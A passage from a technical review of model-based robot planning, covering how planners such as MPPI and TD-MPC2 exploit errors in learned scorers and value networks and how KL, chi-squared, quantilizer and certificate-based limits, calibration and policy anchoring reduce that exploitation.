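with $\rho$ the correlation between true and predicted return across the proposals. It is below $\sigma_{\hat J}$ whenever $\rho$ isn't zero, and the fit preserves the order of true returns only if $\rho$ is positive. A positive gain can therefore be guaranteed exactly when $\rho>0$, though the guarantee then covers only its sign. In the earlier example with true returns of 0, 2, 3 and 1, the correlation is 0.4 and the error spread is 1.02. The rule's weights give an average true return of 1.81, compared with 1.50 for equal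 weights and 1.00 for the top plan.

The guarantee also applies to a plan drawn at random with the given weights, whereas MPPI executes the weighted average of the plans. If the curvature of the true return is bounded, so is the loss from averaging, but nobody knows that curvature for a hand touching a handle. Bakshi and Bose instead measured the loss, which was at most 0.05 standard deviations on every task except the window task, where it was 0.15.

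Over a whole episode, the difference between the planner's return and the clone's can be split into four terms per step: the selection gain, the loss from sampling noise, the effect of averaging, and the effect of what happens after the 20-step horizon. The theorem guarantees only that the first term is not negative, so a planner can satisfy the guarantee at every step and still earn a lower return than the clone.

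For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the number of labels a scorer needs before the theorem allows any search depends on how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labelled pairs did. Bakshi and Bose derive an upper limit on the squared error spread that is proportional to this mismatch, measured for the combination of features where it is worst, and inversely proportional to the number of labelled pairs. This fits the experiment in which a scorer with 97% accuracy on its labels ranked the planner's proposals badly. The result assumes a linear reward and gives no usable number for a neural network.

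### Setting the temperature from 100 comparisons

A planner doesn't know its scorer's error spread. Disagreement between several scorers looks like a substitute, but it underestimated the true spread by a factor of up to 2.8, since scorers trained on the same labels share many mistakes. Bakshi and Bose therefore calibrate the rule on the planner's own proposals:

1. Draw 100 pairs of proposals, and have a person or a simulator judge which plan in each pair is better.
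2. Compute the share $c$ of pairs that the scorer orders the same way.
3. Estimate the correlation as $\hat\rho=\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$. This formula is exact if true and predicted returns follow a joint Gaussian distribution.
4. At every control step, score the proposals with the average of five scorers and set the error spread to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of those scores.
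5. Find the temperature with $\lambda s=\sigma$ and use the chi-squared weights. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, use equal weights.

If the scorer orders 60 of the 100 pairs correctly, the estimated correlation is 0.31 and the assumed error spread is 95% of the spread in predicted returns, so the planner optimizes only lightly. If it orders 90 pairs correctly, the correlation is 0.95 and the error spread is 31%.

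A hundred pairs give a rough estimate. When the true share is near one half, the estimated share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an error of that size shifts the estimated correlation by about 0.16. The drawer scorer with a correlation of 0.07 would order about 52 pairs correctly, so the calibration can't reliably distinguish it from a useless one. An estimate that is too low is harmless, because the rule then only searches less than it could. An estimate that is right on average can still be too high at a particular state. Bakshi and Bose suggest using a lower confidence limit for $c$, which reduces the losses but also some of the gains.

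In simulator evaluations, the calibrated rule lost at most 0.22 standard deviations at its worst state in twelve of the thirteen settings. Where the rule that used the true error spread gained more than 0.2 standard deviations, the calibrated rule achieved 47% to 93% of that gain.

The next table gives true returns over whole episodes, with successful runs in brackets. The two automatic rules adjust the temperature without ranked pairs. Each entry for the calibrated rule averages five separate calibrations, again judged by the simulator.

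| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Worst-case rule, uncalibrated | 460 | 569 | 575 (8/10) | 231 (0/10) | 699 (10/10) |
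| Worst-case rule, calibrated | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

With the automatic temperatures, the planner had higher average returns than the clone on the running robots. On the arm, its return was much lower than the clone's, and with human labels it never opened the drawer.

The calibrated rule succeeded in every run on the arm, while hard search with the same five scorers opened the drawer in only 8 of 10 runs and moved the plate into position in 6 of 10. But the calibrated rule earned only 94% of the clone's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate. With human labels, all five calibrations switched the search off, so the planner executed the average of its noisy proposals. Running the clone without any planner would have been better on these tasks. The calibration can't detect this, because it only tests whether the scorer can choose between noisy proposals,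 and the clone's own plan has no noise. Running a few episodes of the clone alongside the planner would show which earns the higher return.

On Hopper, the rule gained with every calibration set. On the window task, where hard search was safe, its caution cost some return.

### When the judge shares the scorer's mistakes

A real robot has no simulator to rank its proposals, so a person has to rank them, and the same person may have labelled the scorer's training data. Suppose true returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer's error has a variance of 3 and is unrelated to quality, so the true correlation between scores and returns is 0.5. A judge whose mistakes are independent of the scorer's and have a variance of 1 would produce an estimate of 0.35, which makes the planner more careful. If the judge instead makes exactly the scorer's mistakes, the two agree on every pair, so the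 estimate is 1, the assumed error spread is 0, and the planner picks the top-rated plan.

Bakshi and Bose tested this on the drawer by comparing 100 pairs themselves. When the comparisons came from the author whose labels had trained the scorer, the calibrated planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, with a return of 574. When they came from the other author, the planner hardly searched and opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with a return of 845.

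Shared bias may not be the main reason for the difference. Both authors called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left around 30 pairs to calibrate on. These had the clearest differences, so a scorer orders them correctly more often than typical pairs. After a correction for the share of ties, the first author's comparisons also led to success in all 10 runs, with a return of 822. The experiment therefore shows that calibration by the scorer's own labeller can go wrong, but not how much of the damage came from mistakes the scorer and labeller shared. Revealing a shared mistake requires a judge with different mistakes or a measurement of the actual outcome, because a correction for ties cannot detect it.

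### Capping how much more likely a plan can become

Assumptions about a model's mistakes other than the error spread can justify other limits on the planner. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* for artificial agents in general. It ranks the reference policy's actions by predicted return and picks at random from the top share $q$. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, this guarantees that choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of following the reference, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

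This follows from a cap like the one for best-of-$N$. A quantilizer picks any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the reference does, so if no action has a negative cost, its average cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference's. Among all strategies that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest predicted return, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best-rated actions.

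In the earlier example where 1% of plans are traps, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ executes a trap 10% of the time and earns an average true return of about 0.65, compared with −4.5 for picking the best of 256 plans. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer earns −5 because the top 1% of plans are all traps.

The guarantee assumes that a plan may be worse than its rating but never better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of the reference's plans are worth 10 less than the model predicts and the other half 10 more. On average the reference loses nothing, but the top-rated half may contain only the overrated plans, and a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ then loses 10 per plan. If plans can be better or worse than predicted by any amount, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee. If the losses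 have a limit but the gains don't, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation in three simulated games, each with a misleading reward. The agents learned from recordings of people playing, and the quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest misleading reward. In all three games, the quantilizers earned more of the true reward than agents trained to maximise the misleading one. Quantilizing did substantially better than imitating all the recordings on a version of Hopper, with $q=0.01$, but somewhat worse on the other two games. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. It had 380 recordings, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ had 38 to learn from, which may explain the result.

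The essay *When to use quantilization* explains why a likelihood penalty doesn't cap the probability ratio in this way. An agent maximising a mix of reward and log-likelihood tends to put all its probability on one action. With continuous actions, the reference gives any single action zero probability, so the ratio is infinite and the model's error at that action could be any size. This objection holds if the errors can be arbitrary. But if errors change smoothly between neighbouring plans, as in the bound for small corrections to a frozen policy, staying close to the reference in squared distance limits the damage even when the policy is deterministic.

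Replanning weakens the cap because the increases in probability multiply. If each of 150 decisions can make an action 10 times as likely, a particular sequence of 150 actions can become up to $10^{150}$ times as likely. MIRI also reports in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, under the assumption that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

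### KL divergence when errors have heavy tails

MPPI's penalty is KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The failure requires errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Suppose a plan from the reference policy has an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. An optimiser raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise leaves the policy unchanged. This raises the average predicted return by at least about 10, all of it from error.

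| Error above | Reference's probability | Optimiser's probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | $10^5$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | $10^8$ |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the false gain stays at 10 or more. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed error, the false gain can be arbitrarily large while the KL divergence is arbitrarily small. They also prove this for language models trained with a KL penalty.

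In the table, chi-squared divergence grows instead of shrinking, so a limit on it would rule out these shifts. This agrees with Bakshi and Bose's bound, because an error with this tail still has finite variance. If the tail falls only as $t^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite and a chi-squared limit fails too. Raising the probability of an error above a million from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ then adds at least 10 to the predicted return, while the chi-squared divergence is only 0.1. A cap on the probability ratio would still work, since it only requires the average error to be finite. Stricter limits can therefore handle errors with heavier tails.

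This particular construction poses little danger to a planner that weights 256 proposals. The planner can't raise the probability of a plan it hasn't sampled, and it would sample an error with a probability of $10^{-9}$ about once in four million searches. The danger is greater for an optimiser that can search for such plans, for instance with gradients.

Kwa and colleagues note further limits to their result. A scorer with bounded or light-tailed output prevents the failure, and the harmful policies are only some of those that score highly under a KL penalty, so training need not find them. They also checked two language reward models for heavy tails. Most of the distributions they plotted appeared light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. When they searched for text with an extreme reward, the highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL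 divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Light-tailed error isn't enough to make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true return can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of true return, and true return has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of true return. In their example, true return is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for plans with a true return between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The highest predicted returns then belong to mediocre plans with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for predicted return moves the average true return back to 0. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though reward models appear light-tailed.

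### What chi-squared adds when data are limited

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) arrive at chi-squared divergence in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by asking how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The model learned from the reference's behaviour, so its mean squared error is small there. By the same inequality as before, its average error under a new policy is at most the square root of the product of that mean squared error and $1+\chi^2$. In the earlier example of a planner that always reaches into the corner, $1+\chi^2$ is 100, so to guarantee the same accuracy for that planner as for the reference, the mean squared error must be 100 times smaller. That typically takes 100 times as many labels. KL divergence doesn't measure how much more data is needed.

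Language models have been trained with a penalty that adds chi-squared divergence to KL divergence. If rewards range from 0 to $R$ and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, no answer can become more than about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With KL alone, the factor can reach about $\exp(R/\beta)$. For $R/\beta=10$, the two limits are about 11 and 22,026.

Their theorem bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of any alternative policy. With $n$ labelled comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$, where $\chi^2$ is the alternative's divergence from the reference. The trained policy therefore does about as well as any policy the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference. They also construct an example in which direct preference optimisation, a common training method with a KL penalty,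 either exploits the reward model or stays too close to the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The assumptions are demanding. The network must be able to represent the best policy under the penalty, the rewards must be bounded, and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so it shows how errors grow but can't be used to calculate how many labels are needed. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that nobody can observe, and Huang and colleagues state that they don't know how to choose it from data. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids this problem, but the shortfall then grows with $1+\chi^2$ instead of its square root.

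Choosing chi-squared over KL also made little difference in Bakshi and Bose's experiments at a temperature of 0.01. With a single scorer, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs with chi-squared weights and in 11 of 20 with the exponential weights that KL gives. The theorem's guarantee holds only at the temperature that matches the error spread, and 0.01 is far too low.

### A certificate for each decision

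Instead of choosing a penalty, an engineer can test afterwards whether a planner's choice deserves trust. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, a preprint, built such a test for world models that generate a video of what each candidate action would do. Their method is called CURE, for "certify, upweight, rollout, explore". The planner $\pi$ weights actions exponentially around the *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$, the policy that recorded the training data. For each alternative action $b$, the certificate is

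$$\text{Cert}_b=\hat u_\pi-\hat u_b-\hat\varepsilon\,\|\alpha_b-\alpha_\pi\|$$

Here $\hat u_\pi$ and $\hat u_b$ are the predicted utilities of following the planner and of taking $b$, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's error, estimated on separate recordings. The ratio $\alpha_\pi=\pi/\pi_b$ is how many times as often the planner would choose each action as the behaviour policy did, and $\alpha_b$ is the same ratio for a policy that always takes $b$. The norm is a root mean square over the recorded data. If the planner were compared with the behaviour policy instead of $b$, the ratio in place of $\alpha_b$ would be 1 for every action and the norm would be exactly $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The certificate therefore has the same form as Bakshi and Bose's bound, a predicted gain minus error times distance.

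Suppose the recordings contain just two actions, a default push and a rare one. The planner would choose the rare push, and the model's error is 0.1. For a positive certificate, the rare push's predicted advantage over the default must exceed 0.23 if it makes up 25% of the data, 0.46 if it makes up 5%, and 1.42 if it makes up 0.5%. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the advantage can't exceed 1, so a positive certificate is impossible at 0.5%.

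A decision passes if the certificate is above $-\tau$ for every alternative that the data cover, where $\tau$ is a chosen tolerance. In theory, its *regret*, the utility lost compared with the best action, is then at most $\tau$. This guarantee applies only to comparisons with covered actions, because the data can't rule out that an unrecorded action would have been better. It also assumes that the estimates of the error and of the behaviour policy are accurate.

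Kim and colleagues tested the certificate on simulated physics, a simulated robot arm, and a tabletop block-pushing task, the last both in simulation and on real video. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. On the simulated tabletop task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they used a standard measure of video quality to choose the same share of decisions to trust, the trusted decisions had a higher regret (0.49) than the rest (0.26). On a task where the simulated arm pushes a block, decisions that passed had a regret of 0.07 and the others 0.38.

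Part of this success comes from distinguishing well-covered datasets from poorly covered ones. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 over all decisions on the simulated table, but −0.40 among the decisions of any one trained model. The certificate therefore also helps identify good decisions within a dataset, though less reliably. It is also conservative. Only 37% of decisions passed even when 25% of the recordings departed from the default action. The pass rate fell to 25% when 5% of recordings did so, and to 4% when 0.5% did.

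When the certificate fails because some actions are rare in the data, CURE executes those actions and retrains the model on the results. On the simulated table with 0.5% coverage, 300 new recordings cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Collecting 300 recordings from the behaviour policy instead cut it only to 0.38. Spreading the new recordings evenly over all actions did nearly as well as CURE's choice, at 0.31, because almost every action lacked data.

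Averaged over four tasks, the complete method had a regret of 0.39, 0.18 and 0.11 at the three levels of coverage, compared with 0.69, 0.26 and 0.13 for the standard world model. The closest competitor, which chose actions using a cautious estimate from ten world models, had a regret of 0.43, 0.24 and 0.13. These comparisons measure the whole method, including its retraining and extra computation. The planner always chose one action per scene and carried it through to the end, so the comparisons don't test replanning at every step. On the real videos, a separate model estimated the outcomes of actions the robot hadn't taken, because nobody could execute them.

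## What changes when the reference policy learns from the planner?

The reference policies described so far stay fixed while the planner searches. TD-MPC2 and its successors instead train the policy on data that the planner collects, and the planner uses the updated policy in its next search. The reference can then improve, but errors can also pass from the policy to the planner and back.

### The training loop

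TD-MPC2 starts without demonstrations and repeats four steps:

1. The planner acts in the environment, and a *replay buffer* stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The world model and a value network $Q(s,a)$ train on samples from the buffer. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.
3. The policy $\pi$ trains to choose actions that $Q$ rates highly.
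4. In the next search, the policy supplies 24 of the 512 candidate plans. These plans are only three steps long, and $Q$ estimates everything after that, using the action the policy would take in the final state.

In step 2, the value network learns to match the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(s')$$

The recorded action came from the planner, but $a'$ comes from the policy. If the two act differently in $s'$, the target depends on the estimated value of an action that may not be in the buffer.

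### How the gap produces errors

Suppose the planner opens the drawer with a steady pull, so the buffer contains only steady pulls. The value network has no data on sudden jerks and happens to overestimate their value. The policy is trained to maximise $Q$, so it learns to jerk the drawer. Every target for the preceding step then includes this overestimated value, and further training passes the error back to earlier steps.

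An agent that acted with this policy would jerk the handle, see it slip and correct the rating. The planner instead predicts over the next three steps that a jerk would make the handle slip, so it pulls steadily and the buffer never records what a jerk does. The planner still uses the wrong rating to score the end of each plan, so it favours plans that end in states where the jerk is most overrated.

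Even a small error can become large this way. Suppose the network overrates the policy's actions by 1 more than it overrates the recorded ones. If the error on recorded actions is $e$, each target has an error of $\gamma(e+1)$, so $e$ settles where $e=\gamma(e+1)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $e$ is 99, while no true value can exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This error changes which plan the planner chooses only if it differs between the plans' final states, so the average overestimate only roughly indicates how badly the planner will choose.

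### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overestimate on four simulated tasks. It compared the value the network predicted at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner.

| Task | Numbers per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
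| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The estimate for the running humanoid is more than 22 times the true value. The ratio may be this large partly because the true value is small, since a policy that falls over at once gets almost no reward. The overestimate increases with the number of dimensions, as one would expect if more dimensions give the policy more ways to leave the data.

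On the running task, the error grew almost linearly over two million training steps with one-step plans. With three-step plans, it grew faster at first and then more slowly, but stayed large.

The theoretical argument that the gap between planner and policy keeps growing is much weaker evidence of a problem than the measured overestimates. One theorem gives an upper limit on the difference in their returns, which can't show that the difference is large. Another proves that if their returns differ, they must choose different actions. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, even the largest possible difference in return, 100, only requires their action probabilities to differ by 0.005 in some state (in total variation distance).

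### Pulling the policy towards the planner

TD-M(PC)² changes only step 3 of the loop. MPPI ends each search with a Gaussian distribution $\mu$ over the next action, and the buffer now stores this distribution with the state. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\right]$$

The last term is the log-likelihood penalty again, but here it penalizes the policy for departing from the planner, which is now the reference. The $\alpha$ term rewards varied actions and has a weight of 0.0001, compared with 1 for $\beta$. The planner's standard deviation can range from 0.05 to 2, so the penalty is strict only where that deviation was small.

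When the policy is closer to the planner, more of the actions $a'$ in the value targets resemble actions in the buffer. The penalty stays off until the value estimates reach a minimum scale, because imitating a planner that can't yet do anything useful slows learning.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 21 simulated tasks. Fourteen come from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid with 61 action dimensions performs tasks such as running, climbing stairs and balancing. The other seven come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and use a dog and a simpler humanoid. After two million steps, the average return on HumanoidBench, excluding one task with a different reward scale, was more than double TD-MPC2's. On DMControl the average was only slightly higher, with clear gains on three dog tasks and little change on the humanoid. The overestimate shrank substantially on all four tasks where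 they had measured it.

In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) compare TD-M(PC)² with TD-MPC2 on 13 of the HumanoidBench tasks. Average return over the 13 tasks was 362 with TD-MPC2 and 674 with TD-M(PC)². Return rose from 196 to 852 on running, from 210 to 902 on sliding and from 156 to 874 on walking between poles, but stayed at about 100 on the harder of two balancing tasks. They trained TD-M(PC)² for three million steps and took TD-MPC2's scores from public logs of two-million-step runs, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

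The strength of the penalty hardly mattered in Lin and colleagues' test on the trotting dog and the running humanoid. A weight of 0.05 worked about as well as 1, and so did pure imitation, where the policy copies the planner and ignores $Q$. The policy can still improve this way because the planner keeps using $Q$ to find better plans for it to copy.

### One framework for several methods

Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, treat the strength of this pull as a setting that connects earlier methods. In their framework, PO-MPC, the policy maximises

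$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^{\lambda}(s,a)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_p)$$

where $\pi_p$ represents the planner. (This $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL term and has nothing to do with MPPI's temperature.) The value $Q^\lambda$ also subtracts the KL penalties that the policy will incur later in the episode, so the policy avoids actions that lead to states where it would have to depart from the planner. A separate, ordinary value network rates the ends of plans.

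With $\lambda=0$, the policy does not imitate the planner, as in TD-MPC2. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the policy only imitates the planner, as in the policy update of bootstrapped model predictive control (BMPC). TD-M(PC)² is an approximation rather than a special case, because it uses the ordinary $Q$, which doesn't include later penalties. Its objective also favours a narrower policy than a KL penalty would, because it penalises unlikely actions but barely rewards spread.

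The table shows returns after a million steps. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | TD-MPC2 ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=9$ | BMPC ($\lambda\to\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 7 DMControl tasks | 886 | 940 | 939 | 938 | 936 |
| Average of 13 HumanoidBench tasks | 255 | 532 | 723 | 744 | 590 |
| Dog, trotting | 911 | 957 | 943 | 945 | 939 |
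| Humanoid, running | 149 | 899 | 907 | 884 | 828 |
| Humanoid, balancing (easier task) | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |
| Humanoid, balancing (harder task) | 66 | 62 | 68 | 69 | 58 |

On the two tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, any weight above zero again works about equally well. On the easier balancing task, however, return rises tenfold between $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=9$, although results varied widely between runs. No weight helps on the harder balancing task, where Serra-Gomez and colleagues think the agent doesn't explore enough to find a solution.

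The last column doesn't isolate the effect of a very large $\lambda$, because BMPC also trains a different kind of value function. The overestimate also doesn't determine the planner's return. On the trotting dog task, TD-MPC2 scored nearly as well as the other methods, although Lin and colleagues measured an overestimate of 231%.

Imitating the planner raises a further problem, because the stored distributions come from older versions of it. Suppose the buffer contains two distributions for the same state, an early one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and a later one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. PO-MPC trains a separate network $\pi_p$ to summarise such distributions, and the result depends on the direction of the KL divergence:

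| Training loss for $\pi_p$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_p\|\mu_i)$ | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Average of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i\|\pi_p)$ | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first loss puts the reference close to the more confident plan, and the second makes it wide enough to cover both. If both plans had been equally confident, either loss would have centred the reference halfway between them, where the planner may never have acted. The second loss helped the humanoid climb stairs when $\lambda$ was low, but did worse on the easier balancing task, which needs precise movements. On average across tasks, the summary network performed at least as well as the stored distributions.

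### GEM-MPC

A planner can also refresh old targets by searching again from stored states. BMPC and PO-MPC do this for a small part of their data, but it takes time. *GEM-MPC*, a preprint with results on the simulated humanoid, filters the old targets instead. Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026), in *GEM-MPC*, keep a stored plan as a target only if its action $a_P$ passes the test

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_P)}{\lambda}\right)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

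where the actions $a_i$ are samples from the network that would learn from the plan.

The method also uses two policies. One copies the planner's most likely behaviour, and the other seeks high values within a wide distribution around that behaviour. The planner runs a separate MPPI search with each policy and executes the plan with the higher predicted return. It scores the end of each plan by averaging the two policies' value estimates.

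| Method | Average return on HumanoidBench | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| PO-MPC, old plans only | 697 | 6.4 |
| PO-MPC, with some repeated searches | 728 | 14.0 |
| GEM-MPC | 763 | 9.2 |
| GEM-MPC without the filter | 739 | 8.3 |
| GEM-MPC with only the copying policy | 668 | 6.8 |
| GEM-MPC with only the exploring policy | 605 | 7.0 |

GEM-MPC clearly takes less time than PO-MPC with repeated searches. Its gain in return is less certain, because the 95% intervals are almost the same (436–930 for GEM-MPC and 431–919 for PO-MPC).

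The filter relies on the value network, whose errors caused the original problem. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and four sampled actions have ratings of 0, 0, 0 and 5. A stored action then needs a rating of at least 3.6 to pass, although the four ratings average 1.25. If the 5 is an overestimate, that one error can block a stored action that is better than all four samples. Serra-Gomez and Moerland acknowledge that errors in the value estimates can affect the filter.

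### Anchoring in training or at decision time

All these methods pull the policy towards the planner during training, whereas the methods in earlier sections hold the plan near the policy at decision time. Both approaches reduce the distance between planner and policy, but they protect against different errors.

Pulling the policy towards the planner reduces errors in the value network by making its training targets depend on actions that the data cover, but it doesn't limit the planner's search. If the planner finds a plan that the dynamics or reward model overrates, the robot executes that plan and the policy learns to copy it. The real outcome is then recorded in the buffer, so further training can correct the error. This correction is only possible if the system can act and collect new data.

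Holding the plan near the policy limits how far the search can exploit the model's errors, including those in the dynamics. It also keeps new data close to the policy, so the value network is trained on more of the actions it has to evaluate. But it reduces exploration, which is why Lin and colleagues constrain the policy instead. They point out that LOOP, an earlier method that holds the planner near a learned policy, does not match the performance of the original TD-MPC. However, LOOP and TD-MPC are separate methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

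Boyalakuntla and colleagues provide some evidence that training-time anchoring leaves harmful errors behind. Their method, PL-MPC, makes three changes to TD-M(PC)², one of which lowers a plan's terminal value at decision time when several value networks disagree about it. Removing only that change cut return from 387 to 206 on the harder balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task. Each result comes from three training runs and varies a lot between them. The change penalizes disagreement rather than distance from the policy, so the experiment doesn't directly test a decision-time anchor.

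### Fixed and moving references

A moving reference lets a planner improve over many rounds. In the earlier example of pulling the drawer faster by $d$, the model predicts a gain of $2d$, and with a squared-distance penalty of weight 1, the planner moves 1 away from the reference. If the gain is real, a planner with a fixed reference stops at $d=1$ and gains 2. If the reference instead moves to the latest plan after each round, the planner can reach the limit of $d=3$ and gain 6.

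But if the true gain is $2d-d^2$, as in the original example, the same three rounds give true gains of 1, 0 and −3, even though each step is small and within its limit. Retraining the model on the executed plans could prevent this. The true gain stops rising at $d=1$, so an accurate model would predict no benefit from going further. A moving reference therefore depends on the model staying accurate wherever the reference moves.

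Limits on KL divergence add up in a similar way. Suppose each round can shift the mean of a Gaussian policy, with its spread fixed, up to a KL divergence of 0.02 from the previous round's policy, which allows a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. After 50 full shifts in the same direction, the policy is 10 standard deviations from the original, and the KL divergence between them is 50, or 2,500 times the limit for one round. If the direction were random each time, the divergence would average only 1. A persistent model error is dangerous because it keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

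None of the papers on TD-M(PC)², PO-MPC, GEM-MPC and PL-MPC measures how far the policy ends up from its starting point. Their agents start from scratch, so they have no trusted original behaviour to preserve, and training is meant to move the policy far from where it began. This distance matters more for a planner that starts from a cloned or pretrained policy and then updates it.

Two papers give indirect evidence of how much the reference changes. In GEM-MPC, the share of stored plans that pass the filter soon falls below 50% and ends at around 20%. Most old plans therefore no longer score well under the current value network, though this does not measure how far the policy has moved. In PO-MPC, the KL divergence from the policy to the stored plans is larger and more variable than the divergence to the network that summarises them, which is consistent with a planner that keeps changing.

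Researchers could measure the drift by keeping a copy of the original policy and recording the divergence from it after each round. They could also limit the drift by adding a second penalty for distance from the original policy. If the drawer planner is penalized by $w_m$ times the squared distance from its latest plan plus $w_f$ times the squared distance from the original one, repeated rounds settle at $d=1/w_f$, and $w_m$ affects only how fast the plan gets there.

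## When does staying close fail, and what other safeguards help?

Keeping a plan close to a reference policy limits where the planner searches but doesn't correct the model's errors. This protects the planner if the harmful errors lie far from the reference. But some lie close to it, and on some systems a small change in the actions takes the robot to a distant state. A planner kept close to a poor policy also misses improvements it could have found safely with its model.

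### Errors close to the reference

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers, rather than on the average prediction error. If the model misjudges no plan by more than 1, it can overrate the chosen plan by at most 1 and underrate the best plan by at most 1, so the chosen plan is at most 2 worse than the best one. A single large error weakens this guarantee. If the model misjudges 255 of 256 plans near the reference by 0.1 and overrates the other by 5, the average error is only 0.12, but the planner will probably choose the overrated plan.

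Bounds on average error are therefore only a limited safeguard. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), a paper on planners that search over learned codes for actions, bounds the model's average error on the planner's first candidates. The bound is the model's average error on the training codes plus a term for the difference between the distributions of candidates and training codes. Matching the distributions removes this term but not the training error, and the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its sampling distribution.

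Tian and colleagues tested a simple way to keep CEM close to the training data. They clipped every sampled action to the range of that data. As before, the adversarial rate is the share of problems that CEM solved at some iteration and then stopped solving.

| Task | Final success | With clipping | Adversarial rate | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 64% | 61% | 16% | 16% |
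| TwoRoom | 77% | 70% | 7% | 1% |

On Wall, clipping removed some of the failures, because the failing plans there use actions that are too large. On Cube, nearly all the actions were already within the range, and the failing plans combined them into sequences that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, clipping almost eliminated the adversarial plans but still lowered success. The two rates imply that CEM found a working plan at some iteration for about 71% of the problems with clipping, compared with 82.5% without it, so clipping also excluded useful plans.

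Clipping keeps each action within the recorded range, but it doesn't keep the plan close to a policy. A plan that jerks the hand from one extreme to the other at every step can stay within that range, though a cloned policy would be very unlikely to produce it. The test therefore shows that keeping individual actions familiar isn't enough, but it doesn't measure what a policy anchor would have achieved. A tight enough limit on distance from a working reference plan would exclude the failing plans on Cube, so Tian and colleagues go too far in concluding that no limit on the actions can. Such a limit might also exclude the better plans that the search was meant to find.

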